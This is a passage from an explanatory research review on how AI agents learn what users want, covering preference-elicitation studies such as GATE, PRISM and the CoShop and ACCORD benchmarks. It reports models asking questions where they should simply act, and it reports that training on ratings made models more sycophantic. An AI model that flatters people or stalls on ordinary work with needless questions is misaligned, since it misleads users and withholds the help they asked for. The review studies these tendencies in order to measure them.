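This result is less surprising given that few participants had to settle for the middling tasks they hadn't sorted, where a description ought to help most. When the researchers simulated random serial dictatorship on random groups of 50, more than 90 percent of the matches came from the top 15 places on people's lists, which they had sorted with some care. Even in congested markets, 67 percent of participants were choosing from a set that included one of their top ten.

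The design also can't separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of its input data, because Hylland-Zeckhauser used text while the other two procedures used rankings or a single choice. If someone rejected the task Hylland-Zeckhauser assigned them, the model may have misread their description, or the lottery may have given them a task they liked less. A cleaner comparison would also have run random serial dictatorship on rankings derived from the descriptions.

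The same team later varied the length of the list. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a Strange Loop Canon blog essay on markets full of AI agents, describes an experiment in which people wrote a few paragraphs about what they wanted in a job and then ranked between 10 and 100 options. As the list grew, their ranking effort leveled off and the quality of their choices became unstable. The descriptions held up much better, since a model can judge one more option with very little extra computation, and their advantage was again greater in congested markets. Dana could rank four jobs in a minute and gain little from writing about them, but with a hundred openings she would probably give up partway, as the participants did.

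### Letting a model ask the questions

The participants in these studies wrote their descriptions without help. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had already proposed having a language model interview the user, a method they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). Someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their own serve, and the model can ask which.

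The model, in this case GPT-4, receives a prompt containing the kind of preference it needs to learn, the conversation so far, and an instruction to write the most informative next question. The user answers in their own words, and this repeats for five minutes. The model then reads the whole transcript together with a new case and estimates the probability that this user would say yes to it.

Li and colleagues tried GATE on three subjects: which online articles people would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. They also tried three kinds of question. For the bread, these looked roughly as follows:

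| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented case | Is it ethical to steal bread from a big company that won't notice, for a family that can't afford food? |
| Yes-or-no question | Is it ethical to steal bread for a starving child? |
| Open-ended question | How do hunger and poverty affect whether stealing bread is ethical? |

Users could answer all of these in as much detail as they liked. One participant, asked about the big company, said stealing for a hungry family would probably be fine, but stealing to get back at the company would not. A yes-or-no answer would not have captured this distinction.

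The study had 388 participants, with about 20 to 30 for each combination of method and subject. Some had no interviewer and spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. For the articles, two more groups gave only examples, by marking real news stories as ones they would or wouldn't read. One group saw stories chosen at random, and the other saw stories drawn in turn from 15 clusters to cover a wide range.

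At the end, everyone judged the same test cases. If the model gave a 0.8 probability that a user would say yes, it scored 0.8 when the user said yes and 0.2 when the user said no. The researchers measured how far this score had risen after each minute of the interview, compared with a model that had no information about the user, and took the area under the resulting curve. A method that gained 0.1 in the first minute scored higher than one that needed four minutes to gain the same amount.

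By this measure, GATE beat the written paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons, and in 6 of 10 if speed didn't count. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three topics, although the groups were too small to rule out chance in the bread result. On the articles, open-ended questions did significantly better than either way of marking examples. This is direct evidence that people convey preferences better in words than by marking examples, but it comes from only one topic. The study gives less support to paragraphs written unaided, which often did worse than answers people gave when a model prompted them.

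People also overestimated how fully their paragraphs covered their preferences. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their coverage for articles at 5.3 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward. For the bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. With email addresses, the model's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. This may be noise, but one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". Dana could make the same kind of mistake if she told her agent that she wanted only office jobs and then liked a job at a library.

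The interviews were no harder for participants than writing, and participants generally found judging invented cases and answering yes-or-no questions less mentally demanding than writing. The questions also raised issues that participants hadn't considered, more often when the topic was bread or email than when it was articles.

An interviewer who raises new issues could also change people's minds. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often people said yes to each test case after an interview and after writing alone, and found no shift. But with about 30 people in each group, a small effect would be hard to detect, and changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

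GATE was the starting point for much of what followed, but its accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from GPT-4, which is several generations old. In 2025, Li and colleagues published a revised version built around the typical difficulties people have in specifying what they want. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that users often know too little about a subject to have complete preferences, so there may not always be an answer to elicit. GATE also left the choice of questions entirely to the model, an approach its creators soon tried to improve on.

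### Choosing questions by calculation

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, a system that calculates which question would be most informative and uses a language model only for the parts that involve words. All four of GATE's creators worked on the study.

OPEN first prompts GPT-4 to list ten features of news articles that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and to rank them by likely importance. It assumes that each reader gives every feature a weight, and that the weighted total of an article's features determines how much the reader likes it. The weights are unknown, so OPEN generates many guesses at them, which vary most for the features that GPT-4 ranked highest.

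Each question is a pairwise comparison between two imaginary articles with two features apiece. Ten features make 45 such articles and 990 possible questions. For each question q, OPEN calculates the expected information gain:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, q)]

θ stands for the reader's weights, y for the answer, and H for the remaining uncertainty in bits. The formula subtracts the average uncertainty after the question from the uncertainty before it. Suppose OPEN had only four equally likely guesses about the weights left, or 2 bits of uncertainty. A question gains nothing if all four guesses predict the same answer. If three predict that the reader will choose one article and the fourth predicts the other, the expected gain is 0.81 bits. If they split two against two, either answer rules out half of them and the gain is 1 bit, so OPEN would ask that question. In practice the gain is smaller,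 because the system uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which allows for people sometimes choosing the article they like less.

GPT-4 then phrases the chosen question in plain English and writes two sample articles for it. After the reader picks one, OPEN gives more weight to the guesses that made this answer likely, generates new guesses close to them, and selects the next question.

Handa and colleagues tested several versions with about 40 people each. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between real *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. The researchers varied who picked the questions, and also whether GPT-4 or OPEN's formula predicted the choices:

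| Questions | GPT-4 predicts from the transcript | OPEN's formula predicts from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons picked by OPEN | Well below open-ended questions | Best result overall |
| Comparisons picked by GPT-4 | Well below open-ended questions | Below OPEN's own comparisons |
| Open-ended questions by GPT-4 | Best result with this predictor | Not possible |

GPT-4 made far better predictions from free text than from pairwise comparisons, as the theory would suggest. But the formula made better predictions from pairwise comparisons than GPT-4 did from free text. Extra information in an answer helps only if the model interpreting it can use it, and GPT-4 was poor at keeping track of how much each feature mattered.

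This result counts against an agent that simply reads a paragraph and guesses. It doesn't show that comparisons carry more information than text, because the formula can't take free text as input, so text couldn't be tested with it. Handa and colleagues suggest developing open-ended questions that would work with the formula. The ten features also suited the task, but they would not have captured a reader's objection to one particular columnist, which an open-ended answer could have mentioned. A newer model might also close much of the gap.

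Plain language also mattered in the questions. Participants who saw the comparisons as rows of ones and zeros, with a list of what each position meant, conveyed their preferences much less accurately, and one reported being "thoroughly confused". Open-ended questions also had problems. One participant said the chatbot kept asking the same thing in the same way, and another felt that it had its own agenda.

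The researchers also asked people to rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted their choices poorly, which Handa and colleagues take as a warning about any method that relies solely on what people write. The warning may be too broad, because OPEN's predictions also got worse when the researchers reduced its weights to a ranking. Part of the error therefore came from discarding the strength of each preference. Large sets of ratings make it easier to study whether people also misjudge what they want.

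### Words alongside past behavior

Recommendation systems that use records of past behavior most commonly rely on collaborative filtering, which finds people with similar records and recommends what they liked. This fails for newcomers because they have no record yet, which is called the cold-start problem. One remedy is to use a written description of what the person likes. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) found that recommendations based only on such descriptions could compete with methods based on past items when few past items were available.

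Cruz and colleagues tested whether text is useful beyond that early stage. They compared three representations of the same users' preferences: a table of which users had interacted with which items, free-form text profiles, and a table of features that a language model had extracted from the profiles. Predictions from text substantially outperformed collaborative filtering for users with little history and remained competitive as the histories grew. The extracted features kept most of the text's predictive value, and combining all three representations gave the best results.

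The title of their paper, *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, is a stronger claim than these findings support. Adding the histories to the profiles helped, which suggests that the profiles had left out something of value. The success of the extracted features also suggests that a well-designed form could capture much of what the text contributes to prediction. However, the form's designer would have to know which features to include, and here the model found them by reading the text.

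Behavior played a larger role in *Textual User Taste* (2026), which studied profiles of people's listening tastes written by a language model. On their own, the profiles were consistently worse than numerical summaries of behavior at predicting future listening, but they contributed some information that the summaries lacked. To check that the model was using personal information, the researchers swapped the profiles between users. They scored predictions by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right item comes first, half a point if it comes second, a third if it comes third, and so on, then averages the points. A user's own profile raised the score from 0.656 to 0.776, while another user's lowered it to 0.477. So a page of text can hold a good deal of information about one person's taste, though the listeners might not have been able to write these profiles themselves.

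In some areas, examples convey preferences better than written descriptions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had people write instructions for an AI agent and also make a series of choices between lotteries. On average, an agent that saw the choices predicted people's decisions better than one that read the instructions. Lotteries differ in only a few numerical respects, so a small number of choices can reveal a lot about someone's attitude to risk. A written instruction to be "fairly cautious" doesn't settle whether to take $40 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $100. Articles differ in far more ways, which may be why open-ended answers beat marked examples in the GATE study.

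### What counts as the right answer

All of these scores treat a later answer as the person's true preference. The GATE study used a yes or no to each test case, and the OPEN study used a choice between two headlines. Rusak and colleagues needed the follow-up because their rankings were partly random. They acknowledge that it gives only a partial view, since it shows which of three tasks someone liked best that day and doesn't cover the other 47.

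A failed prediction lowers the score by the same amount whether the description was incomplete, the model misread it, or the person answered the test carelessly. The participant who dismissed ".edu" addresses and then accepted one probably made the mistake in the written rule. But if Dana, who needs to leave by four, skims a listing and marks a job that ends at six as suitable, the mistake is in her answer, and an agent that correctly predicted the job wouldn't suit her would lose points.

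The form of the test can also favor one method. OPEN learned from pairwise comparisons and then had to predict pairwise comparisons. None of the scores measured the benefit of information that people can put in a paragraph but not in a ranking, such as a reason that would let an agent notice when a limit no longer applies.

Most participants also had little to lose. Choosing the wrong article wastes a few minutes, and choosing the wrong survey perhaps half an hour. The MBA students had a semester at stake, but they gave their preferences only as rankings, while the language model worked out the companies' preferences among students. So it remains unknown whether written descriptions would have led the students to better projects.

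Rusak and colleagues suggest a more demanding use, for traveling nurses who choose among thousands of short hospital contracts. A nurse might prefer large city hospitals and accept night shifts if the pay made up for them. The nurse would then work for weeks or months under a contract suggested by the agent, based on its interpretation of those preferences. Researchers could later ask whether the nurse would take the same contract again. That would be a better standard than a ranking made in ten minutes, although a nurse who was happy with the contract might still have preferred one that the agent never suggested.

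## Rating data: whether people reward what they say they want

Someone who asks an AI model for short answers may still rate long ones highest. Checking this requires written preferences and ratings from the same people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains both, collected in late 2023 from 1,500 people on Prolific. The participants came from 75 countries, with samples of about 300 each in the UK and the US that roughly matched the census. The group still leaned White, Western and educated, and everyone had to speak English.

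| When | What each participant supplied |
|---|---|
| Survey, in words | Two to five sentences on how an AI model should behave, whatever the task |
| Survey, on sliders | How important it is that a model is factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on, from 0 to 100 |
| During each conversation | A score from 1 to 100 for every answer |
| After each conversation | How well the best answer did on the same attributes, how much each one mattered to the choice, and written feedback |

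The written question asked people to imagine instructing a model. They could list traits it should always show, content they didn't want to see, and changes for particular settings such as storytelling. The median answer was 40 words.

Participants then held up to about six conversations, some about anything they liked and others about their values or a controversial topic. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing a number, and continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers told the models to keep to about 50 words so that length would not affect the scores.

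The importance people gave an attribute in the survey was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for their choices. Kirk and colleagues offer several explanations. People may struggle to say what they want in the abstract, or may say what they think researchers hope to hear. Perhaps none of the responses they could choose from was what they wanted. Someone who cares about safety may have talked only about recipes, or may have briefly enjoyed provoking an "anti-woke" model without wanting one in general. In the last three cases, the survey answer could still be accurate.

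### What 1,500 people asked for

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the written answers by which of about 50 values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of answers, and no other value came up in as many as a quarter. Kindness or support came up in 23 percent, usefulness and politeness in 22 percent each, and protection from harm in 21 percent.

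These figures understate what people want, because a short paragraph shows only what came to mind first. On the sliders, the average importance of "factual and informative" answers was 89 out of 100, so many people who left truthfulness out of their paragraphs must have wanted it too. But the sliders make it hard to tell one participant from another, since factuality, helpfulness and good writing all averaged between 87 and 90.

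The sliders also can't show what people mean by "factual". Most of those who wrote about truthfulness used only a word or two, such as "accurate". Among those who said more, some wanted the model to present every side so they could decide for themselves, and one participant insisted that "multiple worldviews are represented with equal weight." Others wanted expert consensus and reputable sources, or peer-reviewed science. Still others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular, and complained about censorship. These preferences can conflict. On vaccine safety, for example, a model can't both defer to expert consensus and give every worldview equal weight.

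Some requests contradicted each other. Of the 229 people who brought up whether a model should seem human, 131 wanted it to, 76 didn't, and 22 gave mixed or unclear answers. On guardrails, meaning limits on what a model will discuss or produce, 106 people were in favor and 38 were opposed.

Many people also attached conditions, separating what a model should do by default from what it should do if requested. One wrote that it should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that pairwise comparisons cannot capture such distinctions. That goes a little too far, because comparisons on enough different prompts would show people favoring a formal answer to one and a playful answer to another, though someone would have to think of including those prompts. The survey question invited people to describe different settings, so their answers don't show how often people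 would add conditions unprompted.

### Whether two readers find the same values

All these percentages depend on someone's reading of the answers. One researcher read all 1,500 and made informal notes on 400. The researchers then asked a language model to build its own categories, but these grew too broad or repetitive as it read more answers. So they adapted a published list of values, and the same researcher marked each value in each answer as wanted, rejected, mixed or absent. A language model did the same for the full set, and a second person did it independently for a tenth of the answers.

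To measure agreement, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two coders would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average kappa across the values was 0.49 between the two people, 0.55 between a person and the model on the same sample, and 0.51 between the researcher and the model on all the answers.

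Scores like these conceal a lot of disagreement about uncommon values. Suppose two coders each find a request for privacy in 100 of 1,000 answers. By chance they would agree on 82 percent of the answers, mostly ones that neither marked. If kappa is 0.5, they agree on 91 percent, but each coder marked only 55 of the 100 answers that the other marked.

Truthfulness leads by enough that this much disagreement doesn't change its rank, but the order of kindness, usefulness and politeness probably isn't reliable. The two people seem to have disagreed mainly because each had a consistent but different idea of what labels such as "helpful" and "customisation" covered. The model tended to find more values than the researcher did. It seems to agree with the researcher as well as the second person does, but this may overstate its agreement, because the researcher had seen the model's labels before doing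 the full coding.

A misreading matters more for an agent acting for one person than in a survey, where some errors cancel out. If the agent reduced Dana's paragraph to a list of values, the list might well depend on which model interpreted it. It would be safer for the agent to keep her original wording and reread it when a new case came up.

### Three ways to measure an attribute

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests whether people who say they care about an attribute reward it more in their ratings. It uses 29,347 scores from 1,396 PRISM participants, who rated answers to their own opening messages. It compares only answers that the same person received to the same message, so a generous rater or an easy question couldn't distort the results.

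To run this test, they had to decide what makes one answer more factual than another, and they tried three measures:

| Measure | How it works for factuality | Average extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| Text feature | Counts numbers and capitalized words in the answer | 0.00 |
| Weighted mix | Combines 12 text features in the way that best predicts how factual other participants found answers | 0.33 |
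| Model's reputation | Averages other participants' opinions of how factual the model's answers were | 0.85 |

The last column covers all seven attributes in the study and shows how many more rating points people gave for an attribute if they had ranked it one standard deviation higher among their priorities. People's priorities were unrelated to their ratings when attributes were measured by text features, but people did favor what they had said was important when attributes were measured by the models' reputations.

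The text features probably failed because they were poor measures. The count of numbers and capitalized words in an answer was almost unrelated to whether participants found it factual and informative, and the count of cautious phrases was unrelated to whether they found it safe. So the zero in the table is weak evidence that people don't know what they want.

The result for reputations could simply reflect that everybody likes good models. To check, Chen and colleagues mismatched the attributes, for example by pairing the importance of one attribute with models' reputations for another. In a separate analysis of reputations alone, the correct pairs averaged 0.93 and the mismatched ones −0.06, so people's priorities were fairly specific. However, a reputation averages many people's opinions, so it is less noisy than a feature of a single answer, which may explain part of its advantage. The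 effect is also small on a 100-point scale.

By comparison, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, and refusals or phrases like "as an AI" subtracted 2.14. The sliders didn't cover any of these features.

### Asking for shorter answers

Participants often mentioned length in their written feedback. Chen and colleagues searched the feedback for a set of word patterns and found that 7 percent of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24 percent asked at least once for longer or more detailed ones.

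People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave less weight to length in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. By these estimates, someone who always asked for shorter answers would give length 6.16 points less weight than someone who never mentioned length. That is enough to cancel the usual advantage of a longer answer, although few people asked so consistently. The relationship was weaker but still clear when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. Knowing how a person had ranked the seven abstract attributes added nothing detectable.

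A specific request is therefore more informative about length than a general priority, which is encouraging for agents that act on written instructions. But participants made these requests after reading several answers, so they were partly reacting to those answers. Oddly, requests that people wrote straight after a conversation had no detectable relationship to their ratings in that conversation.

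The word patterns were also crude. An independent coder checked a sample and judged that about three-quarters of the requests the patterns flagged were genuine, but that they had found only about a fifth of all such requests. They missed indirect ones, such as a wish for more examples. People can apply narrow categories like these more consistently, though. The coder's judgments about requests for shorter or longer answers agreed closely with labels from an earlier AI-assisted check (kappa = 0.91). The disagreement about values may therefore have come more from the breadth of labels like "helpful" than from the vagueness of what people wrote.

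### Predicting the next rating

A practical test is whether knowing something about a person helps to predict which of two answers they will prefer. A general model that treated everyone alike got 65.8 percent of pairs right. Chen and colleagues then added different kinds of information:

| Addition to the general model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Requests in the person's feedback on other conversations | +0.13 |
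| Which models the person had liked in other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's written wishes for AI | +0.06 |
| Importance sliders, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| A more flexible general model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Adding the best personal information corrected about one pair in 770, while improving the general model corrected about one in 90. Among the personal additions, only written requests produced a gain clearly above zero, and even that gain might not remain clear after correcting for the number of things the researchers tried.

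However, this is a weak test of written wishes. The researchers relied only on a software score of how closely each answer resembled the person's text in meaning. If someone writes that a model should never swear, a polite answer about pasta complies with the request but doesn't resemble it. Using a language model to interpret the wishes as instructions might have worked better.

There was also little data on each person, since the median participant held six conversations. People differed in how much they liked longer answers. If those preferences follow a bell curve, the estimates imply that about one person in eleven rates longer answers lower. But six conversations are too few to identify those people. When the researchers estimated each person's preference for length separately from each half of their conversations, the two estimates were almost uncorrelated.

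### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants about 22 months after the first study. By then 32 percent used language models daily, up from 5 percent. When shown what they had written in 2023, 92 percent agreed that it still represented their preferences. Still, 47 percent edited it when invited to, usually by a small amount. Some softened a rule by adding exceptions.

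This may overstate how stable people's views are, because it is easier to agree with your own words on a screen than to write the same thing again from scratch. The 530 people who came back may also have had steadier views than those who didn't.

The participants then talked to four versions of an AI model without knowing which was which. After one answer from each, they picked their favorite:

| Version | Share of first choices |
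|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 22.0% |
| Trained on all participants' ratings | 28.5% |
| Also adapted to this person's ratings | 31.8% |
| Given a written profile of this person | 17.7% |

Models given written profiles did worse than models given no personal information. Participants hadn't written these profiles. Some contained only facts such as age and employment, and others also included a language model's summary of the person's wishes, conversations and ratings. The models given profiles also wrote the shortest answers, and most of their disadvantage disappeared when Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers expect profiles to work better in stronger ones. Training on individual ratings added little to training on everyone's. Scores after full conversations differed by 1.46 points out of 100.

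People weren't fully consistent, which limits how well these choices can be predicted. They scored and ranked the same four conversations, but they gave their top rank to the conversation they had scored highest only 69 percent of the time.

To test how well a language model could stand in for each person, the researchers gave GPT-4o the person's demographics, written statements and four conversations. It identified the person's favorite 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Some of this success would have come from picking versions that most people liked. GPT-4o also ranked the first conversation it was shown as the best more than twice as often as the last, whereas people only slightly favored the last position.

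### Why words and ratings come apart

Chen and colleagues draw on a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people have limited access to what caused a judgment and, when asked, fall back on a plausible theory of what ought to have mattered. People's explanations are therefore right only when that theory happens to be right, which it isn't when the real influence was something less obvious.

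The reasons participants gave in PRISM fit this account. If they thought an answer did well on an attribute, they tended to name that attribute as a reason for choosing it, but their reasons had very little relationship to measurable features of the text. A person who says they chose an answer because it was informative could be truthfully reporting their impression, but they may not have noticed that the answer seemed informative partly because it was long.

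Nisbett and Wilson's argument is about causes, however, so limited insight casts more doubt on the reasons people give for a choice than on their wishes for the future, which aren't claims about causes. "I want a model that admits when it doesn't know" can be a sincere and considered preference even if the same person gives high marks to a confident mistake.

In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap the option a person picked for one they rejected, and many people then explain the swapped option as if they had chosen it. People might likewise endorse an old statement that no longer fits them, which could account for part of the 92 percent agreement in PRISM-X.

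The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of retrieving one they already hold. On this view, people formed one preference in the survey, where a question about AI in general brought truth and safety to mind, and another in the rating task, where an answer on the screen drew attention to how well it read. The results can differ without either being false, because there was no earlier preference for them to match. If so, an agent's questions can also help form the preferences they are meant to discover.

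### Whether to trust the words or the ratings

A gap between what people say they want and what they rate highly is a reason to doubt their words only if the ratings are a better guide to what they want, and raters have known weaknesses. In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in a first answer multiplied the odds that someone would choose it by about 1.57. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model grade the conversations for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise, on a ten-point scale. Each additional point went with 2.25 more rating points, even after they adjusted for length. The versions trained on people's ratings were also more sycophantic than the others. But specific, tailored content was about twice as strongly related to ratings as sycophancy was, so raters were also rewarding something useful.

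Favoring longer answers may not be much of a mistake in these data. The original PRISM answers were short, and about 13 percent of them stopped mid-sentence. More than three times as many participants asked for longer answers as for shorter ones, so their stated preferences about length largely match their ratings.

Flattery is harder to defend. Some participants asked models to validate their feelings, but others wanted a model to challenge their views, and 18 percent objected to models that take sides or try to influence people. The averages don't show whether the people who wrote that they objected to flattery also rewarded it in their ratings.

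Ratings are least reliable when people can't judge what they are rating. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 random PRISM conversations and found that 12 contained factual claims, and nine of those 12 had at least one error. In two cases the participant had picked the answer with the most mistakes. These people almost certainly didn't want errors, so their written requests for truth are better evidence than their ratings. But another participant dismissed correct statements about COVID vaccines as propaganda. That person may also have asked for the truth, and a model would have to decide whose idea of truth to follow.

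Ratings deserve more trust on tone or ease of reading, because the reader's reaction is most of what matters there. If Dana asked her agent for brief updates but kept marking the long ones as more useful, the agent would have good reason to ask whether she still wanted them brief. Researchers could do the same on a larger scale by showing people where their stated preferences and ratings conflict, pointing out any factual errors they missed, and asking a few weeks later whether they stand by the preferences or the ratings.

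## Simulated users: preferences that are incomplete or not yet formed

Researchers can learn what a real person wanted only from what that person says, chooses or rates, and these can disagree. Many researchers therefore test agents on simulated users. They write a list of preferences, and a language model uses it to play the user in a conversation. They can then count how many of the preferences an agent discovered, and test many agents on the same simulated user without tiring a human participant.

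Researchers can also control what a simulated user doesn't know yet. In most tests with simulated users, the user can answer any question about their preferences, so an agent does best by asking as many questions as possible. Saracay and colleagues object that this treats every user as an expert.

### Learning what to want

Suppose Dana wants her first pair of hiking boots and gives the agent her size, budget and a color. She doesn't know that some boots run narrow, or that the depth of the lugs (the rubber studs on the sole) affects which ground she can safely walk on. If the agent asks what lug depth she prefers, she can't give a useful answer.

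Saracay and colleagues built a model of such users called CoPref. Each simulated user has a target item, and the user's preferences are that item's features. The preference state is the set of features on which the user has formed an opinion so far. It starts small and can only grow. The user can talk only about features in the preference state, and can judge recommendations only by them. This turns Slovic's idea of constructed preferences into a program, with three kinds of feature taken from research on how shoppers judge products:

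| Kind of feature | Example for boots | What adds it to the preference state |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | A question is enough |
| Experience | How high the boot should reach | Seeing real examples |
| Credence | Lug depth | A technical explanation |

Dana's state starts with her preferences on size, price and color. Asking her about lug depth doesn't change it. If the agent shows her a low boot and a high one, she can form a view on height. If it explains that deep lugs grip mud better, she can form a view on lug depth too. Without that explanation, two boots that differ only in their soles would look equally good to her, and she might pick the wrong one even if the agent had found the right one.

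To check the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people, recruited by word of mouth, to imagine buying a sweater. For each of ten features, such as the neckline, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44 percent asked for both examples and explanations. They then stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 percent after reading an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for every participant.

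The study supports the claim that people start with gaps, which differ from person to person. It gives weaker support for the rules about what fills those gaps, because participants received only the kind of help they had requested. It doesn't show that examples would have failed where an explanation worked.

### The shopping benchmark

CoShop, the benchmark built on this model, has 300 simulated users based on real records of clothing purchases, movie ratings and book ratings. Each user's target is the last item the real person bought or rated highly. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches a catalog of roughly 27,000 to 39,000 items, and recommends five items. The user picks one, and the agent and user succeed only if it is the target.

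Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 percent of the time when it received the complete preferences at the start, but only 27.6 percent when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0 percent of the time with users who could answer any question, but 27.7 percent when users needed examples or explanations for some features. GPT-5.2's 56 percent on clothing was the best result for any model in any catalog, and no model got above 20 percent on books.

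The agents asked many questions but taught the users little. None of the five models regularly explained technical features, and they often described their examples by features the user had already mentioned. GPT-5.2 ended 37 percent of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already said. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, had the best average, about 36 percent. When the researchers replaced its descriptions of items with full catalog entries, its average rose to 46 percent, though a real shopper might not read entries that long.

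The percentages are a poor guide to how often real shoppers would be disappointed. A "complete" set of preferences has about 37 features for clothing and 88 for a movie or book, which is closer to a description of one item than to what a person wants. If someone ends up with a different sweater and likes it just as much, that counts as a failure. The researchers also sorted features by comparing each person's purchases with the catalog. This made the author's name a credence feature for every reader, meaning one they need a technical explanation to form a preference about, even though people can have a favorite author without one. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, because the agents and targets stayed the same while the users' knowledge changed.

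### Wishes that can't be met

CoPref users never change their minds or compromise. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on users who do, in 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios. Its example is someone who wants a flight to New York. The last two columns show how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, satisfied each kind of preference, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Kind of preference | Example | When the simulated user reveals it | Shopping | Travel |
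|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Travel dates the user forgot to mention | When the agent asks | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Soft | Few layovers, if possible | Flexibility emerges when the agent reports difficulty | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | A budget below every fare | The fallback emerges when the agent says nothing fits | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | A checked bag, once a fare includes one | When the agent mentions that feature | 0.23 | 0.65 |

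Soft preferences score well partly because missing one still earns some credit. Averaging scores across preferences can also hide a poor purchase. One user wants a protein powder that is dairy-free, gluten-free, non-GMO, strawberry, under $45 and in a 19-serving pack. Strawberry is unavailable, but the user would accept vanilla. Missing the non-GMO preference still earns 0.4 points. An agent that bought a vanilla powder with genetically modified ingredients in the wrong size would score 4.4 out of 6, or 0.73. When agents had to satisfy every preference, the best results were 29 percent in shopping and 21 percent in travel.

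The very low score for triggered preferences in shopping should be treated with caution. The simulated user buying protein powder reveals the wish for 19 servings only if the agent mentions that size, and deflects a general question about sizes. Real shoppers may not behave that way. The shopping scenarios also contain only about 35 triggered preferences in total. In travel, unachievable preferences were about as hard as triggered ones.

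The researchers also tried prompting the models to consider, before each step, whether they were unsure what the user wanted. This didn't reliably help. Some weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns, while the stronger ones mostly behaved as before.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asked about every gap would be exhausting. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when a gap matters. Suppose Dana can accept only one job. Her agent knows that she likes the school best, but not whether she prefers the hospital to the library.

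If the school makes an offer, the agent can accept it without asking, because the missing comparison doesn't affect the answer. If only the hospital and the library make offers, the agent has to ask. If every offer is for a job that ends at five, asking which she prefers won't help, and the agent should propose loosening the four o'clock limit.

In symbols, let A(p) be the set of acceptable actions if the user's preferences are p. The agent looks at what all the possibilities have in common:

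R = A(p₁) ∩ A(p₂) ∩ …

If there is a school offer, R contains "accept the school", so the agent acts. If there are only hospital and library offers, each is acceptable under just one of the two orderings, so R is empty and the agent asks. If no action meets the requirements under any ordering, the agent proposes the smallest permitted change that would make such an action possible.

The researchers turned this rule into 4,320 puzzles about meetings, apartments and similar choices. The puzzles came in matched pairs, and only one puzzle in each pair called for a question or a change. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6 percent of puzzles. Of its 321 mistakes, 303 were on puzzles where it should simply have acted. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same tendency.

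These models intervened too readily, whereas the shopping agents failed to discover much of what users wanted. This may be because the puzzles made the missing comparison obvious, while a simulated shopper doesn't mention that a preference is missing. Models may respond more to whether a gap is visible than to whether it matters. Astra's accuracy also depended on the test's wording, rising to 97.6 percent when the prompt specified what each kind of reply had to contain and asked for supporting evidence.

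The rule doesn't account for how likely each possibility is or how serious a mistake would be. An agent that was 99 percent sure which sandwich Dana wanted would still have to ask, which would be tiresome when ordering lunch, though sensible when deciding on a job offer.

### A model that answers for the student

Business schools such as Wharton assign places in courses with a mechanism that uses each student's values for whole schedules. With 25 courses there are 53,130 possible schedules of five, far too many to rank. Students instead enter a value for each course and adjustments for pairs that go well or badly together, and they often make mistakes. In a later version of the mechanism, students also compare schedules two at a time.

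*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to compare course schedules on a student's behalf. The student writes one paragraph, perhaps saying that labs should be in the morning and that courses D and E overlap. The language model reads it and answers roughly 300 comparisons. A neural network then learns from the answers how much the student values each schedule.

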